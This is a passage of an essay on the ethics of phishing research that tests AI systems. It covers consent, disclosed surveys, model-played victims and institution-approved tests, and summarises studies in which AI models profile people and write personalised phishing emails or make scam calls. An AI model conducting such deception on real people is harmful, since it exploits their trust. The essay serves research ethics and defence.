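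Both suggestions require researchers to mention fake messages, so they give up some of the vagueness that made authorised deception attractive for phishing studies. That seems worthwhile. Although a notice so general that nobody thinks of fake emails has little effect on the click rate, it tells volunteers little more than "a study on emails" would when they decide whether to take part.

### A design for phishing tests

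A phishing study could tell volunteers what they are agreeing to without telling them exactly when it will happen. Suppose the teacher's consent form says that she may receive simulated phishing messages during the next six months. It explains that an AI system may search for public information about her to write the messages, that the links are harmless, that the researchers will record whether she clicks, and that some people feel embarrassed afterwards. She chooses which channels the researchers may use and which topics they must avoid, and she gets a word she can use to stop the test. The first message arrives at least a month later, on a date the researchers pick at random.

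The agreement protects a volunteer's right to choose whether to be deceived. She knows what kind of deception to expect, and the researchers withhold only its timing and form. But they lose some surprise, because she may check her email more carefully than someone who never signed up.

The delay between a volunteer's agreement and the test gives her time to change her mind and return to her usual habits. It mainly makes the measurement more accurate, and it works best if she stops thinking about the study. This raises an ethical problem, because she can't easily withdraw from an agreement she has forgotten. Her circumstances may also change. A topic that seemed harmless in January could be painful in May, after a death in the family. A monthly reminder that lets her revise her choices would help, but each reminder would also put her back on guard. One reminder halfway through, followed by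 some weeks without a test message, seems a sensible compromise. The delay also makes the study take longer, which matters if a company wants the result before it releases a model.

Limits on topics and channels protect a volunteer from the messages most likely to hurt her. She might allow her personal email but not her phone, and rule out messages about her health or her family. These limits make the test less realistic, because a criminal would use a family emergency. They also give her a rough idea of where to expect the test, though researchers can make this harder to guess by offering choices about many topics and channels they do not plan to use. If the study compares messages by AI systems with messages by people, the same limits should apply to both, so that neither has better material.

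A stop word makes it easy for volunteers to leave the test. It matters most in a voice call, where a persuasive caller can keep someone on the line who would have closed an email. When a volunteer uses it, the researchers must stop at once and confirm that the call was theirs. The drawback is that volunteers can use the word to check anything suspicious, which a criminal's target cannot do. Researchers should count people who stop during an attack as having resisted it, since dropping them from the results would make the attack look more successful than it was.

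Warning the teacher to expect harmless phishing also creates a risk, because she may mistake a real attack for part of the study and click out of curiosity. Researchers should therefore use the form to ask her to treat every suspicious message as real, and to give her a number to call if she is unsure. These precautions make the test a little less realistic still, but without them she would be less safe than before she joined.

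### Do people find tests more acceptable when they have agreed to them?

There is some evidence that they do, though it comes from workplaces. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues asked 793 people in Britain to imagine reviewing a plan for simulated phishing at their own company (*What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, a 2025 workshop paper). Each person read one of 16 versions, which differed in whether employees had consented beforehand, whether the email promised a pay rise, and what happened to people who clicked. Participants rated the plan from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable).

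| Feature of the plan | Change in the acceptability rating |
|---|---|
| Employees consented beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promised a pay rise | −0.47 |
| People who clicked had to do training | +0.29 (not statistically significant) |
| People who clicked had an interview with the employer | −1.64 |
| People who clicked lost their jobs | −3.37 |

Prior consent raised the rating modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schwab and colleagues also report an overall effect of r = 0.28 for consent. The consequences for people who clicked mattered more. By these estimates, a plan with consent and an interview would score lower than a plan with neither. A research team cannot sack its volunteers, so it avoids the worst penalties, but the result suggests that consent would not make up for treating people badly when they click.

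The average rating was 5.4, but many people chose the ends of the scale and few chose the middle. Simulated phishing therefore seems to divide people, which is a reason to ask each volunteer. Participants were rating a written plan for a company and had not received any fake emails, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of how research volunteers would feel.

Schwab and colleagues also asked participants in the experiment how likely they would be to click on an email they knew was their employer's test. The average answer was 2.1 out of 10, and prior consent made no significant difference. A few people said they might click out of curiosity or in protest. These answers only cover emails known to be tests, though, and a volunteer who mistakes a real attack for a test could come to harm, even if this is rare.

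### Who signs up

Researchers at the University of Utah raised a different objection when their ethics board considered a standard warning about deception. Relias Media's *Deceiving subjects* reports that one of them, Rhodewalt, complained that they would have to tell people to take part only if they were the kind of person who didn't mind being deceived. A study that recruits this way might measure only how such people behave.

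For phishing, the likely worry is that the warning attracts people who are confident that they can spot a fake. Schwab and colleagues offer a little support for this, since people who enjoy technology found simulated phishing more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.12, and people who find a plan acceptable may still not volunteer for it. Confident people may also be wrong about their abilities, in which case they would click as often as anyone else. In Martin and Katz's experiment, nobody declined after reading the warning, but those people had already come to a laboratory to earn $20, which is a different decision from signing up for six months of possible phishing.

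Miller and colleagues' answer, that people who decline did not want to be deceived, addresses the ethical side of this objection but not the statistical side. Researchers can at least measure the problem by reporting how many people read the full description and declined, and by asking those people their age and how confident they are about spotting phishing. Self-selection matters most when researchers want to estimate how many people in a whole population an AI system could fool, and less when they randomly assign volunteers to messages from different systems, because each system's messages then go to a similar mix of people.

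## Full disclosure with no live attack

A volunteer who has agreed to simulated phishing still faces an attempt to fool her in her own inbox. Some researchers think people should instead know that they are judging simulated scams, and that no deceptive message should reach them in ordinary life. The retired teacher would read the email about her choir rehearsal at a desk, knowing it was fake, and say what she would have done with it.

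Telling a participant everything and sending no live attack makes consent much simpler. She knows what she is agreeing to, can refuse for any reason, and has no false beliefs for the researchers to correct afterwards. She is also unlikely to be distressed, since there is no attack for her to fall for and be embarrassed about.

Full disclosure also lets researchers test more messages on each person. In a live test, they can send someone only a few before she catches on, but if she knows the messages are part of a study, she can judge a dozen versions in one sitting. Researchers can then compare her responses with one another, so differences in how trusting people are matter less. If this comparison is enough to show which of two AI systems writes the more convincing message, the Canadian policy would rule out deceiving people to answer the same question.

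### Ranking messages written for you

Researchers at Brigham Young University developed a method called the Threshold Ranking Approach for Personalized Deception (TRAPD). *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026.

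Forty-one people gave the researchers details such as their job, hobbies and a recent social media post, and 25 came back for an interview. Each of the 25 received 12 messages on printed cards, six by GPT-4 and six by students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. Participants ranked the cards from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point above which they would intend to click. Without that mark, the researchers couldn't tell from the ranking whether even the top message would have worked.

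Participants placed 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students' messages above the marker. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly range from 3 points in the students' favour to 16 points in GPT-4's. The topic made a clearer difference, as participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

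The interviews also revealed a flaw in the comparison. Most students had written a placeholder instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced these with shortened links. Ten of the 25 participants said they distrusted shortened links. GPT-4 had left only one placeholder, so some of its lead may come from the links rather than the writing. A live test would have had the same flaw, but a click rate alone would not have shown it.

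Participants had consented to share their details and knew that they would later evaluate messages created for them. The researchers did not say whether people or an AI system would write the messages, and did not at first say that the messages were simulated phishing. Francia and colleagues present TRAPD as a way to preserve informed consent, which is a generous description given that omission. The omission was far milder than in the live email tests, because participants were sitting with an interviewer and a stack of cards and had nothing to click. Still, the study met only the "no live attack" half of the standard, because it did not fully disclose what people were judging.

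### Saying what you would do

The same group came closer to full disclosure in a later survey. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. On the consent page, the researchers told participants that they would evaluate simulated spear phishing messages, that the messages were fictional and AI-generated, and that collecting their details carried a privacy risk, and asked them not to enter anything confidential.

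Participants then entered their name, employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. An AI model, GPT-4o, used these details to write eight emails for each person during the survey. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The researchers collected 1,436 assessments.

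| What the model could use | Average convincingness (0–100) | Chose "open the link" |
|---|---|---|
| Employer only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly differed from the first in how often people chose the link. The reasons participants gave help explain why the earlier details had less effect. Personal details made an email more convincing if they fitted the person's work, but less so if they were wrong, as when an email told one participant to bring lesson plans that were not part of the job.

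A live version of this study would have sent people fake emails mentioning real colleagues and real projects. The recipients might have asked those colleagues about the emails, or forwarded them. Francia and colleagues chose a survey to avoid putting participants, their coworkers and their employers at risk. The case for disclosure is strongest here because the live test would be hard to defend.

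Disclosure did not remove every risk. Participants agreed to read emails that did not exist yet, and the researchers had no documented step for screening the text before it appeared. The researchers also listed the risk that someone might later remember a simulated message as real, but decided that a debriefing was unnecessary because participants already knew the messages were fake. That is a reasonable response to concerns about deception, but a one-sentence reminder at the end that the coworker had never said any of it could have helped prevent false memories.

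### Listening to recorded scam calls

Voice scams are harder to test live, because a caller can press someone who hesitates. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 4,100 US adults, who heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call. The recordings used several AI voice systems, with human voices for comparison. They covered five kinds of scam, from a call about a bank card to a call from a relative in distress. The researchers also interviewed 12 people.

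Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the caller's request, rising to 36% in the relative-in-distress scenario. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, and the best AI voices were rated about as highly as human ones.

No scam call reached anyone's phone. Whether a survey like this gives full disclosure depends on how its consent form describes the recordings. "You will hear some phone calls" would omit that the calls are scams and that participants will hear a frightened relative asking for help. Someone whose family has been through a real emergency might want to know that beforehand.

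*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a smaller study, tested only whether 22 people could tell human voices from AI-generated ones in 16 recordings of scam scripts. Their accuracy was close to chance, although they were moderately to highly confident in their answers. A task like this needs no deception, but it can't show who would have done what the caller asked.

Asking people whether they would comply doesn't capture the whole attack. A fake call from a relative in distress works by frightening people, and a survey is ethically attractive because it frightens them much less. Participants also have to imagine that the voice belongs to someone they love. Researchers can't remove the distress from this kind of scam and still measure its full effect.

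### From what people say to what they do

Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* knew that every email was fake, yet they chose to open the link in 36.9% of their responses. They were presumably predicting what they would do on a working day if they didn't know the emails were fake.

People may not be good at predicting whether they would click. The retired physician in the Reuters investigation could not explain his click even afterwards, so he could hardly have predicted it. *Engineered Persuasion* reports that 93% of participants were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing, but that there was no reliable association between confidence and choosing to open the link.

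A warning makes people look for flaws, so they should predict that they would say "no" more often than they actually would. Francia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have read more closely than they would at work, particularly as they had just answered questions about phishing. In the voice survey, listeners took most of the human callers for AI, which suggests that they were suspicious of every voice. Even so, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports a role-play test of an AI caller in which 20 of the 60 people with the most explicit warnings disclosed sensitive information.

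Because their answers have no consequences, participants could overstate or understate how likely they are to fall for an attack. They may say "I would open it" too readily, but someone who wants to seem sensible in front of a researcher can just as easily say "I would report it", when at work she might be too busy to bother.

The stated rate in a survey can also be too high because everyone in a survey pays attention to the message, while some people in a live test never see it. In an older phone test, described in ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), researchers made simulated scam calls to 3,000 people. Of these, 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit of their Social Security number, well below the 16.5% in the voice survey. But only 256 people kept listening to the scam, and 112 called back after a voicemail. If those two groups include everyone who heard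 the scam out, at least 40% of them entered a digit.

The two studies used different scripts and different people seven years apart, and people who stay on the line are probably more trusting than those who hang up. So we can't use the studies' figures to convert survey results into real-world rates. But the figures show that a survey result can look too high or too low depending on whether we count everyone the scammer calls or only those who listen.

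The answer options also make the results hard to interpret. Nearly a third of all responses in *Engineered Persuasion* were "investigate", which could mean phoning the IT department, as a security trainer would hope, or opening the link to see where it goes, which is a click. The voice survey's 16.5% includes people who were unsure, some of whom would surely have hung up. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, criticises user studies that measure only whether people find a message credible or recognise it as phishing. People can recognise a scam and still click, or work out that an AI system wrote a message without realising that it is a scam.

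Francia and colleagues acknowledge that TRAPD does not estimate real click rates and that nobody has yet checked its threshold against live behaviour. A local newspaper article, the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), omitted these caveats. It reported, citing the university, that AI messages "fooled people 28% of the time" and that students had sent the messages to participants. In fact, the participants had sorted printed cards, and the 28% was the share of messages they said they would click on.

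### Do comparisons survive the warning?

A defender of disclosure can give up on estimating real click rates and still claim that comparisons between versions are valid. If a warning makes people equally suspicious of every version, the most effective one will still rank first.

This is plausible for large differences, but the warning may not affect every version equally, because careful readers mark messages down for mistakes. The participant who noticed the lesson plans might have missed them between two meetings, so a survey may understate how well a personalised but slightly wrong email would work. It may also favour an AI system that makes fewer factual errors over one that is better at deceiving people in a hurry. The size of this distortion is unknown, but researchers could measure it by giving the same pair of messages to warned readers and to people in a live test.

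Researchers can deal with part of the problem without deceiving anyone. *Engineered Persuasion* contained no genuine emails, so it could not separate people who were good at spotting phishing from people who were suspicious of everything. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a study of ageing and phishing, used a test that can make this distinction. Its researchers told participants that some of 40 emails were phishing and some were safe, and asked them to rate each one. They then compared how often people suspected the phishing emails with how often they suspected the safe ones. Someone who distrusts everything scores badly on this test because she flags the safe emails too. The same method could show whether a new AI system's messages are hard to tell from real ones, even for readers who are on guard.

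Disclosed studies are a sensible first step when a company wants to compare two models or learn which details make a message believable. They are a poor basis for telling a government what share of the public would fall for an attack. Researchers who want to run a live test should have to say which of these questions they are asking, because only estimating the share of the public who would be fooled clearly requires a live test.

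### Replacing the person with a model

Some researchers go further and have a language model play the victim, responding to messages as a person might. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* instead used models as graders, to score the text of about 18,000 AI-written emails. In either case, nobody has to consent to being a target, and researchers can run thousands of attacks overnight.

In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), one language model sends phishing messages on a social media platform to another model playing the victim. The researchers improve the attacks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the messages that work best, varies them and tries again. They say that the effect on real people is uncertain, and that researchers disagree about how well language models predict human decisions.

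The method supports the conclusion that an attacker could use such a loop to find new strategies with few resources, but not a claim about how many people those strategies would fool. Repeated selection makes the simulation an even less reliable guide to that number, because it favors whatever persuades the simulated victim, including strategies that exploit quirks no person shares. A model playing a tired office worker also reads the whole message, while a worker who is actually tired might skim it.

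A fair check would give people and simulated victims the same messages and compare their responses. TRAPD offers an inexpensive way to start. Researchers could give a model each participant's details and the same 12 messages, ask it to rank the messages as that person would, and compare its ranking with the real one. If the two matched well, researchers could use the model to screen out weak messages before showing any to people. But a good match would only show that the model can predict what people say in a study, not what they do with their own phones.

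## Permission from an institution instead of the individual

Suppose the teacher had not yet retired, and the head of her school let researchers test the whole staff. The email about the choir would arrive among her other messages, and she would not know about the study. The researchers could observe what she normally does, but only the head would have agreed to the test.

Some researchers think it is acceptable to test people without their individual consent if an institution permits the test and those running it protect people in other ways. Studies with volunteers are more respectful, because volunteers at least chose to take part in research, but they are less realistic, because volunteers know they have joined a study.

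### Messages that seemed to come from friends

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent phishing emails to students aged 18 to 24 who had not agreed to take part. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes how they collected lists of friends from social network sites and forged emails from one friend to another. The emails linked to a website outside the university that asked for the student's university password. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address.

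The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid password, which is a stricter measure than a click. The university's login system checked each password, and the researchers did not store it.

| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Entered a valid password |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 (72%) |
| An invented stranger | 94 | 15 (16%) |

Any student who entered a password saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and to try again later. The researchers wanted to count how many people stayed fooled, and some students came back more than 80 times. The researchers did not need this second deception to measure whether the attack worked, and it wasted students' time near the end of the semester.

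The study involved 1,731 people. The researchers sent the emails to 921 of them and used the names of the other 810 as senders. Afterwards, everyone received an explanation and a link to a blog where they could comment. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people asked the researchers to remove them from the study.

The comments are harder to interpret. The Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info* (2005) reported more than 40 early comments, most of them furious. The journal version of *Social Phishing* counts 440 posts after three days and calls the majority supportive. But by then a popular technology website had sent outsiders to the blog, and some of them abused the students who had complained. The supportive majority is therefore weak evidence of how the participants felt.

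### The argument for waiving consent

The university's ethics board gave the phishing experiment a full committee review and waived consent. Jagatic and colleagues had argued that telling students about the experiment beforehand would affect the outcome.

Markus Jakobsson and Peter Finn later defended such waivers in print. Jakobsson had helped to run the study, and Finn served on the university's review board, according to The EDU Ledger's *University sets lure to find depths of online security threats*. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz had already argued that an ethical experiment must expose participants to no risk, while an accurate one must not give a success rate that is bound to be higher or lower than a real attack's. These aims conflict when precautions change how people see the message.

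CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research group, quotes the core of Finn and Jakobsson's 2007 argument. They expect that a phishing study will not harm people's welfare as long as the researchers keep any personal information secure. They claim that deceiving people or waiving the requirement for their consent does not violate a personal right, because nobody has a recognised absolute right to know the truth. They also doubt whether researchers should always debrief people.

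The claim about rights is a reasonable reading of the regulation. A board may waive consent only if the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights, and if the lack of consent always adversely affected them, no board could ever grant a waiver. But the students may still have lost something important. Most rights can be overridden, but researchers need a good reason to do so.

The claim about welfare is too narrow, because people can feel embarrassed or angry about being tricked into typing a password even if it is kept safe. CAIDA also objects that the two did not explore ways to measure how much consent changes behaviour, and asks what would be wrong with a cautious estimate of how many people fall for phishing. If the problem is so large, even an underestimate should persuade policymakers.

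Finn later set stricter terms. In 2018, he and a co-author acknowledged that phishing experiments without consent go against widely accepted requirements, but argued that researchers can run them ethically with four safeguards:

- they minimise the risks
- they protect confidentiality and privacy
- they let people opt out before the research begins
- they debrief people afterwards

The opt-out is the biggest difference from the Indiana study. To offer it, researchers have to tell everyone that a study is coming, which makes the test less of a surprise. The opt-out can protect the people who would object most, but it is still weaker than consent because someone who never reads the emailed notice counts as willing.

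### AI-personalised emails to university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. For people with public information online, AI models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose an invented sender who would appeal to them, and composed an email. This cost about $0.03 per email. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 people by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic email.

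| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. The 10.0% rate is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered, so the comparable figure is 10.4%. The result for the human writer is based on only 99 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a third.

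In Czybik and colleagues' study, AI personalisation somewhat less than doubled the click rate among people who had public information online. The researchers sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people in this group, and 32 of the 547 who received them clicked (5.9%). Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates its effect, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online and may differ from co-workers who did.

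These rates are also far below the 54% that Heiding and colleagues measured when they sent AI-personalised emails to university volunteers. The messages and the people differed, so the gap may be unrelated to consent. But the volunteers expected marketing, while the staff had just heard that phishing was coming. Volunteers can therefore make a study unrealistic by trusting its emails too much, as well as by being too suspicious.

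### What the staff knew and who approved the test

The researchers ran the study within the university's regular phishing awareness training. All staff received an email announcing the training, with links to material on spotting phishing. Its instructions were to delete anything suspicious and not to click, even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. The announcement did not give the dates of the test emails, which began a week later and continued for two weeks. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the training, with information about the study. A week after the last test email, all staff received a message that the exercise was over. Czybik and colleagues describe this message as a debriefing that clarified the study's purpose.

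Staff heard much more beforehand than the Indiana students did. But the researchers describe the announcement as being about the training, and they do not report telling staff that the training included research or that AI models would compile profiles of them. Someone who expected the usual fake password reset would not have guessed that.

No ethics board reviewed the study. Neither the university in Braunschweig nor the researchers' own institution has one, which Czybik and colleagues call common in Europe. The university's administration and security officer reviewed the design, and data protection officers at both institutions approved the handling of personal data. The personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had approved the training and the requirement to take it. Researchers elsewhere in Europe have obtained ethics review. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*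 reports that regional ethics committees and the hospital cleared a phishing simulation at a Norwegian hospital, and it also mentions obtaining informed consent.

The researchers did not ask for consent, and staff could not opt out or withdraw. Czybik and colleagues justify this with the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence, arguing that they added little risk because staff would have received generic phishing anyway and a person checked every AI-written email, removing four. They say withdrawal was incompatible with anonymity. The council required that nobody be able to link clicks to individuals, in case managers punished them, so the researchers could not identify a person's clicks to delete them.

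This is a good reason not to offer withdrawal afterwards, but it doesn't explain why nobody could refuse the profiling beforehand. The researchers could have let staff ask for the generic email instead of the personalised one. Those people would still have completed the mandatory training, and nobody would have needed to track their clicks. The researchers did ask permission in a small side trial that used ChatGPT to build profiles of "consenting individuals". Sending personal data to an outside company adds a privacy risk, but staff might also want a say before being profiled on the researchers' own computers.

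To their credit, Czybik and colleagues say that others should not treat their design as a general template.

### Two company studies with different safeguards

Researchers at ETH Zurich ran two studies with large companies that already sent test emails to their staff. The earlier one, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight phishing emails, and 32% clicked at least once. The company cancelled another planned email, a simulated fraud posing as a message from the chief executive, because it caused confusion.

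The company's head of information security approved the study. Employees generally knew that the company might test them, but they gave no informed consent to the study and received no debriefing. The company showed a training page to half of the employees if they were fooled, but those in the other half who were fooled did not learn that they had failed a test.

Lain and colleagues did not submit the study to their ethics board, because they received only anonymised data and their university does not require review for analysing it. But they also helped to design the experiment, developed one of the warnings it tested and advised the company on dividing employees into 12 groups. An ethics board could have asked, for example, why the company should not tell everyone the truth at the end.

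Lain, Jost and colleagues did go to their ethics board for the later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), and the board waived consent. The company, which operates in Switzerland, sent three emails to each of 4,554 employees. At the end, it sent them a detailed explanation and gave them 60 days to have their data removed. Only 14 (0.3%) did so, which suggests that researchers can offer removal without losing much data.

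| Study | What people knew beforehand | Ethics board | What they heard afterwards | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana students | Nothing | Yes | Debriefing email | Removal on request; 7 asked |
| First company | That the company runs phishing tests | No | Nothing, apart from a training page for some | None reported |
| Second company | That the company runs phishing tests | Yes | Debriefing email | 60 days to remove data; 14 did |
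| Braunschweig staff | That phishing training was about to start | No | Message ending the exercise | None |

None of the four let people opt out before the emails arrived, so none had all four safeguards Finn later called for.

### Would these studies qualify for an American waiver?

Of these studies, only the one at Indiana had to satisfy the American waiver conditions, but they are a useful yardstick for the others.

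To show that the risk is minimal, researchers usually compare their tests with real phishing. In the 2021 study, Lain and colleagues argue that employees regularly receive real malicious emails, so the tests exposed them to nothing worse. This argument works well for a generic message about a parcel but badly for the Indiana emails, because students do not ordinarily get forged messages from their friends, and nearly three-quarters of the students who got them in the study gave up their passwords. The Braunschweig emails fall somewhere in between, because staff would have received phishing anyway, but the researchers replaced a generic email with one more likely to fool them.

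A board must also find that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. The Indiana researchers had the strongest case for this, since students who knew about the experiment might have checked with their friends before clicking. In the 2024 study, Lain and colleagues also say that people change their behaviour when they know researchers are observing them. But these employees already knew that their company sent fake phishing emails. A notice that researchers might use the results of future tests, with a way to opt out, would have told them little new about what to expect in their inbox. The Braunschweig researchers announced the phishing to everyone and still measured a clear difference between generic and personalised emails, so that comparison was possible with advance notice. Getting signed forms from thousands of people is much harder than sending them a notice, and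 a board could reasonably waive the form but still require the notice.

The condition about identifiable information is easier to meet. The Indiana and Braunschweig researchers needed identities to tailor their emails, and in the company studies the researchers received data without names.

The effect on people's rights and welfare depends on what happens to those who are fooled. In Braunschweig, anonymity meant that no manager could find out who had clicked. The second company study was worse in this respect, despite its ethics review. To test whether the threat of consequences helps, the researchers had the company email some employees after they failed a test, with a copy to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. In the three groups that faced this, 414 people failed at least one test. Lain and colleagues write that compulsory training has no negative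 consequences, but an employee may well mind her manager knowing that she was fooled, and the manager would still know after her data was removed from the study.

The last condition is that people receive relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate. The Indiana study and the second company study meet this condition, but the first company study does not. It is hard to see why telling those employees would have been inappropriate once the tests were over. The Braunschweig message is harder to judge without its full wording. For comparison, *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes how researchers who tested staff at a Dutch ministry told everyone the next day that the emails were part of an experiment. They also explained its purpose and design, how they had protected people's privacy, and where to send questions.

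On this reading, a board applying the American rules would have good grounds to reject the first company study as it stood and to ask for changes to the second. It could approve the Braunschweig study if staff received a fuller explanation. The Indiana study meets most of the conditions. Finn said it also met the minimal-risk condition, but that is doubtful.

### Can employees refuse?

The main objection to these tests is that employees cannot freely refuse an employer. If the teacher does not want researchers to try to trick her, she has to complain to the person who decides her timetable and writes her references. In Braunschweig, she could not have refused at all. Students are in a similar position with the university that grades them.

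Asking employees for consent does not fully solve the problem, because those who are afraid to refuse will also sign a form. It would help for researchers to collect the answers themselves and never tell the employer who declined. Schwab and colleagues recommend that organisations obtain informed consent before including employees in simulated phishing. They warn that tests can damage trust and describe a case at Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company. After years of layoffs and pay cuts, the company sent staff fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, which angered employees and caused a public outcry, even though the company had the right to manage its own email.

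An elected council is a better source of permission than a head of security, because its members answer to the people who will receive the emails. In Braunschweig, the council and the administration required the test to be announced in advance, although Czybik and colleagues thought this would bias the results. The council also insisted on anonymity. These were two of the most important protections the staff had. But a council cannot know that one member of staff has a stalker and would be frightened to learn that a stranger had been researching her online.

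Defenders reply that such tests are already ordinary security practice. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes guidance on running them, *Don't take the bait* (2017). Both companies in the ETH Zurich studies had testing programmes before the researchers arrived. An employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its network, and an employee who accepts a work email account can expect some checks on how she uses it. If she is going to receive a fake parcel notice anyway, letting researchers count the clicks changes very little for her.

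This reply is strong for tests the employer would have run in the same form without the researchers. It doesn't cover what researchers add, such as AI-written profiles or emails copied to managers. It also doesn't show that the ordinary practice is good. Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm note in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* that researchers and practitioners disagree about how far these campaigns reduce vulnerability, and that organisations increasingly run them because it seems common practice. In the first company study, Lain and colleagues found that employees who saw the voluntary training page after a mistake later fell for more phishing emails than those who didn't see it.

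The reply is weaker still when an AI developer wants to know how well its new model deceives people. The developer has no network to protect at the teacher's school, and the school can train its staff without the newest model. Staff training and the developer's research need separate permission. The school could send its usual test to everyone, and the researchers could ask the teacher directly whether their AI system may look her up and write to her about the choir. Fewer people would take part in the research, but the school would no longer be agreeing to it on her behalf.

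## Whether telling people spoils the measurement

If the researchers ask the teacher directly for permission to phish her, she may read her email more carefully from then on. Every argument for hiding the phishing depends on the size of that change. A small change does not justify hiding it, since almost any consent form might cause one. The change has to be so large that researchers can no longer answer their question, and most of them have assumed that it is without measuring it.

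### Warned and unwarned people on the phone

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* gives the most striking figures on warnings. The researchers tested an AI phone agent called ViKing on 240 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played the secretary of a fictitious company and had a page of company information, some of it public and some sensitive. The agent phoned each person three times, with the calls in random order. In two calls it posed as a harmless caller, such as a courier who needed the company's address. In the other call it tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. The researchers had invented all three, so nobody could lose anything.

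There were four groups of 60, and each got more explicit instructions than the one before.

| What the group heard beforehand | Gave away the secret |
|---|---|
| Play a secretary and be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone scammers have already attacked this company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

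The figures for the two middle groups follow from the paper's counts of failed calls. Overall, 124 people (52%) gave away the secret. On average, each increase in warning strength roughly halved the odds of disclosure, although the last made little difference. Even allowing for the small groups, the true drop in disclosure from the first group to the last is probably at least 25 percentage points. A warning can therefore have a large effect, but the attack could still be measured, since a third of the most strongly warned people fell for it.

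These warnings included instructions for doing the job, which a consent form does not. Someone who has only been told to be professional must guess whether a secretary may hand out the chief executive's number, and a helpful secretary might. One participant who gave it out said afterwards that their real employer never does. Some of the drop from 77% to 33% may therefore come from people learning the rules of an imaginary job. A teacher who signs a consent form that mentions simulated phishing learns that a test may come, but not what to do about a message from her choir.

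The timing was different too. ViKing called within a session designed to last about 15 minutes, while people were waiting for the phone to ring. In a live test, weeks can pass between the consent form and the message, and nobody knows how quickly the extra caution wears off.

The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers ran them one after another instead of assigning people at random. Of the 1,099 people who started, 781 left without submitting anything. The researchers suspect that many had opened several studies at once to reserve a place, but if the stricter instructions put more people off, the later groups were not like the earlier ones. Everyone in all four groups had also opted in, on Prolific, to studies that use deception, so the experiment can't show how that general agreement affects behaviour.

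### Telling people that a study is about phishing

An older experiment is more relevant to the question about consent. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role play, and told only half of them that the study was about identifying phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

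Parsons and colleagues found that the informed half became better at telling phishing from genuine emails, not just more suspicious of everything. In the ViKing experiment, by contrast, some people in the later groups refused to give even public financial information to a harmless caller, which looks more like general caution. Better judgement is hard to correct for because it probably protects people more against clumsy fakes than against convincing ones.

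*Why do some people manage phishing e-mails better than others?* (2012), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, also reports that informed participants managed phishing emails better. Its sessions lasted one hour and took place in a computer laboratory. In *The design of phishing studies* (2015), Parsons and colleagues used the 117-person experiment to argue that studies which prime people to look for phishing have limited application elsewhere.

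That warning is fair for laboratory studies and supports the claim that disclosure changes behaviour, but it applies much less to a live test. The informed participants had a reason to look for phishing in the emails in front of them, whereas a volunteer who hears about phishing in January has months of ordinary email to get through. The uninformed participants also knew they were in a study, so they were not a substitute for people going about their day.

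### The setting matters as well as the warning

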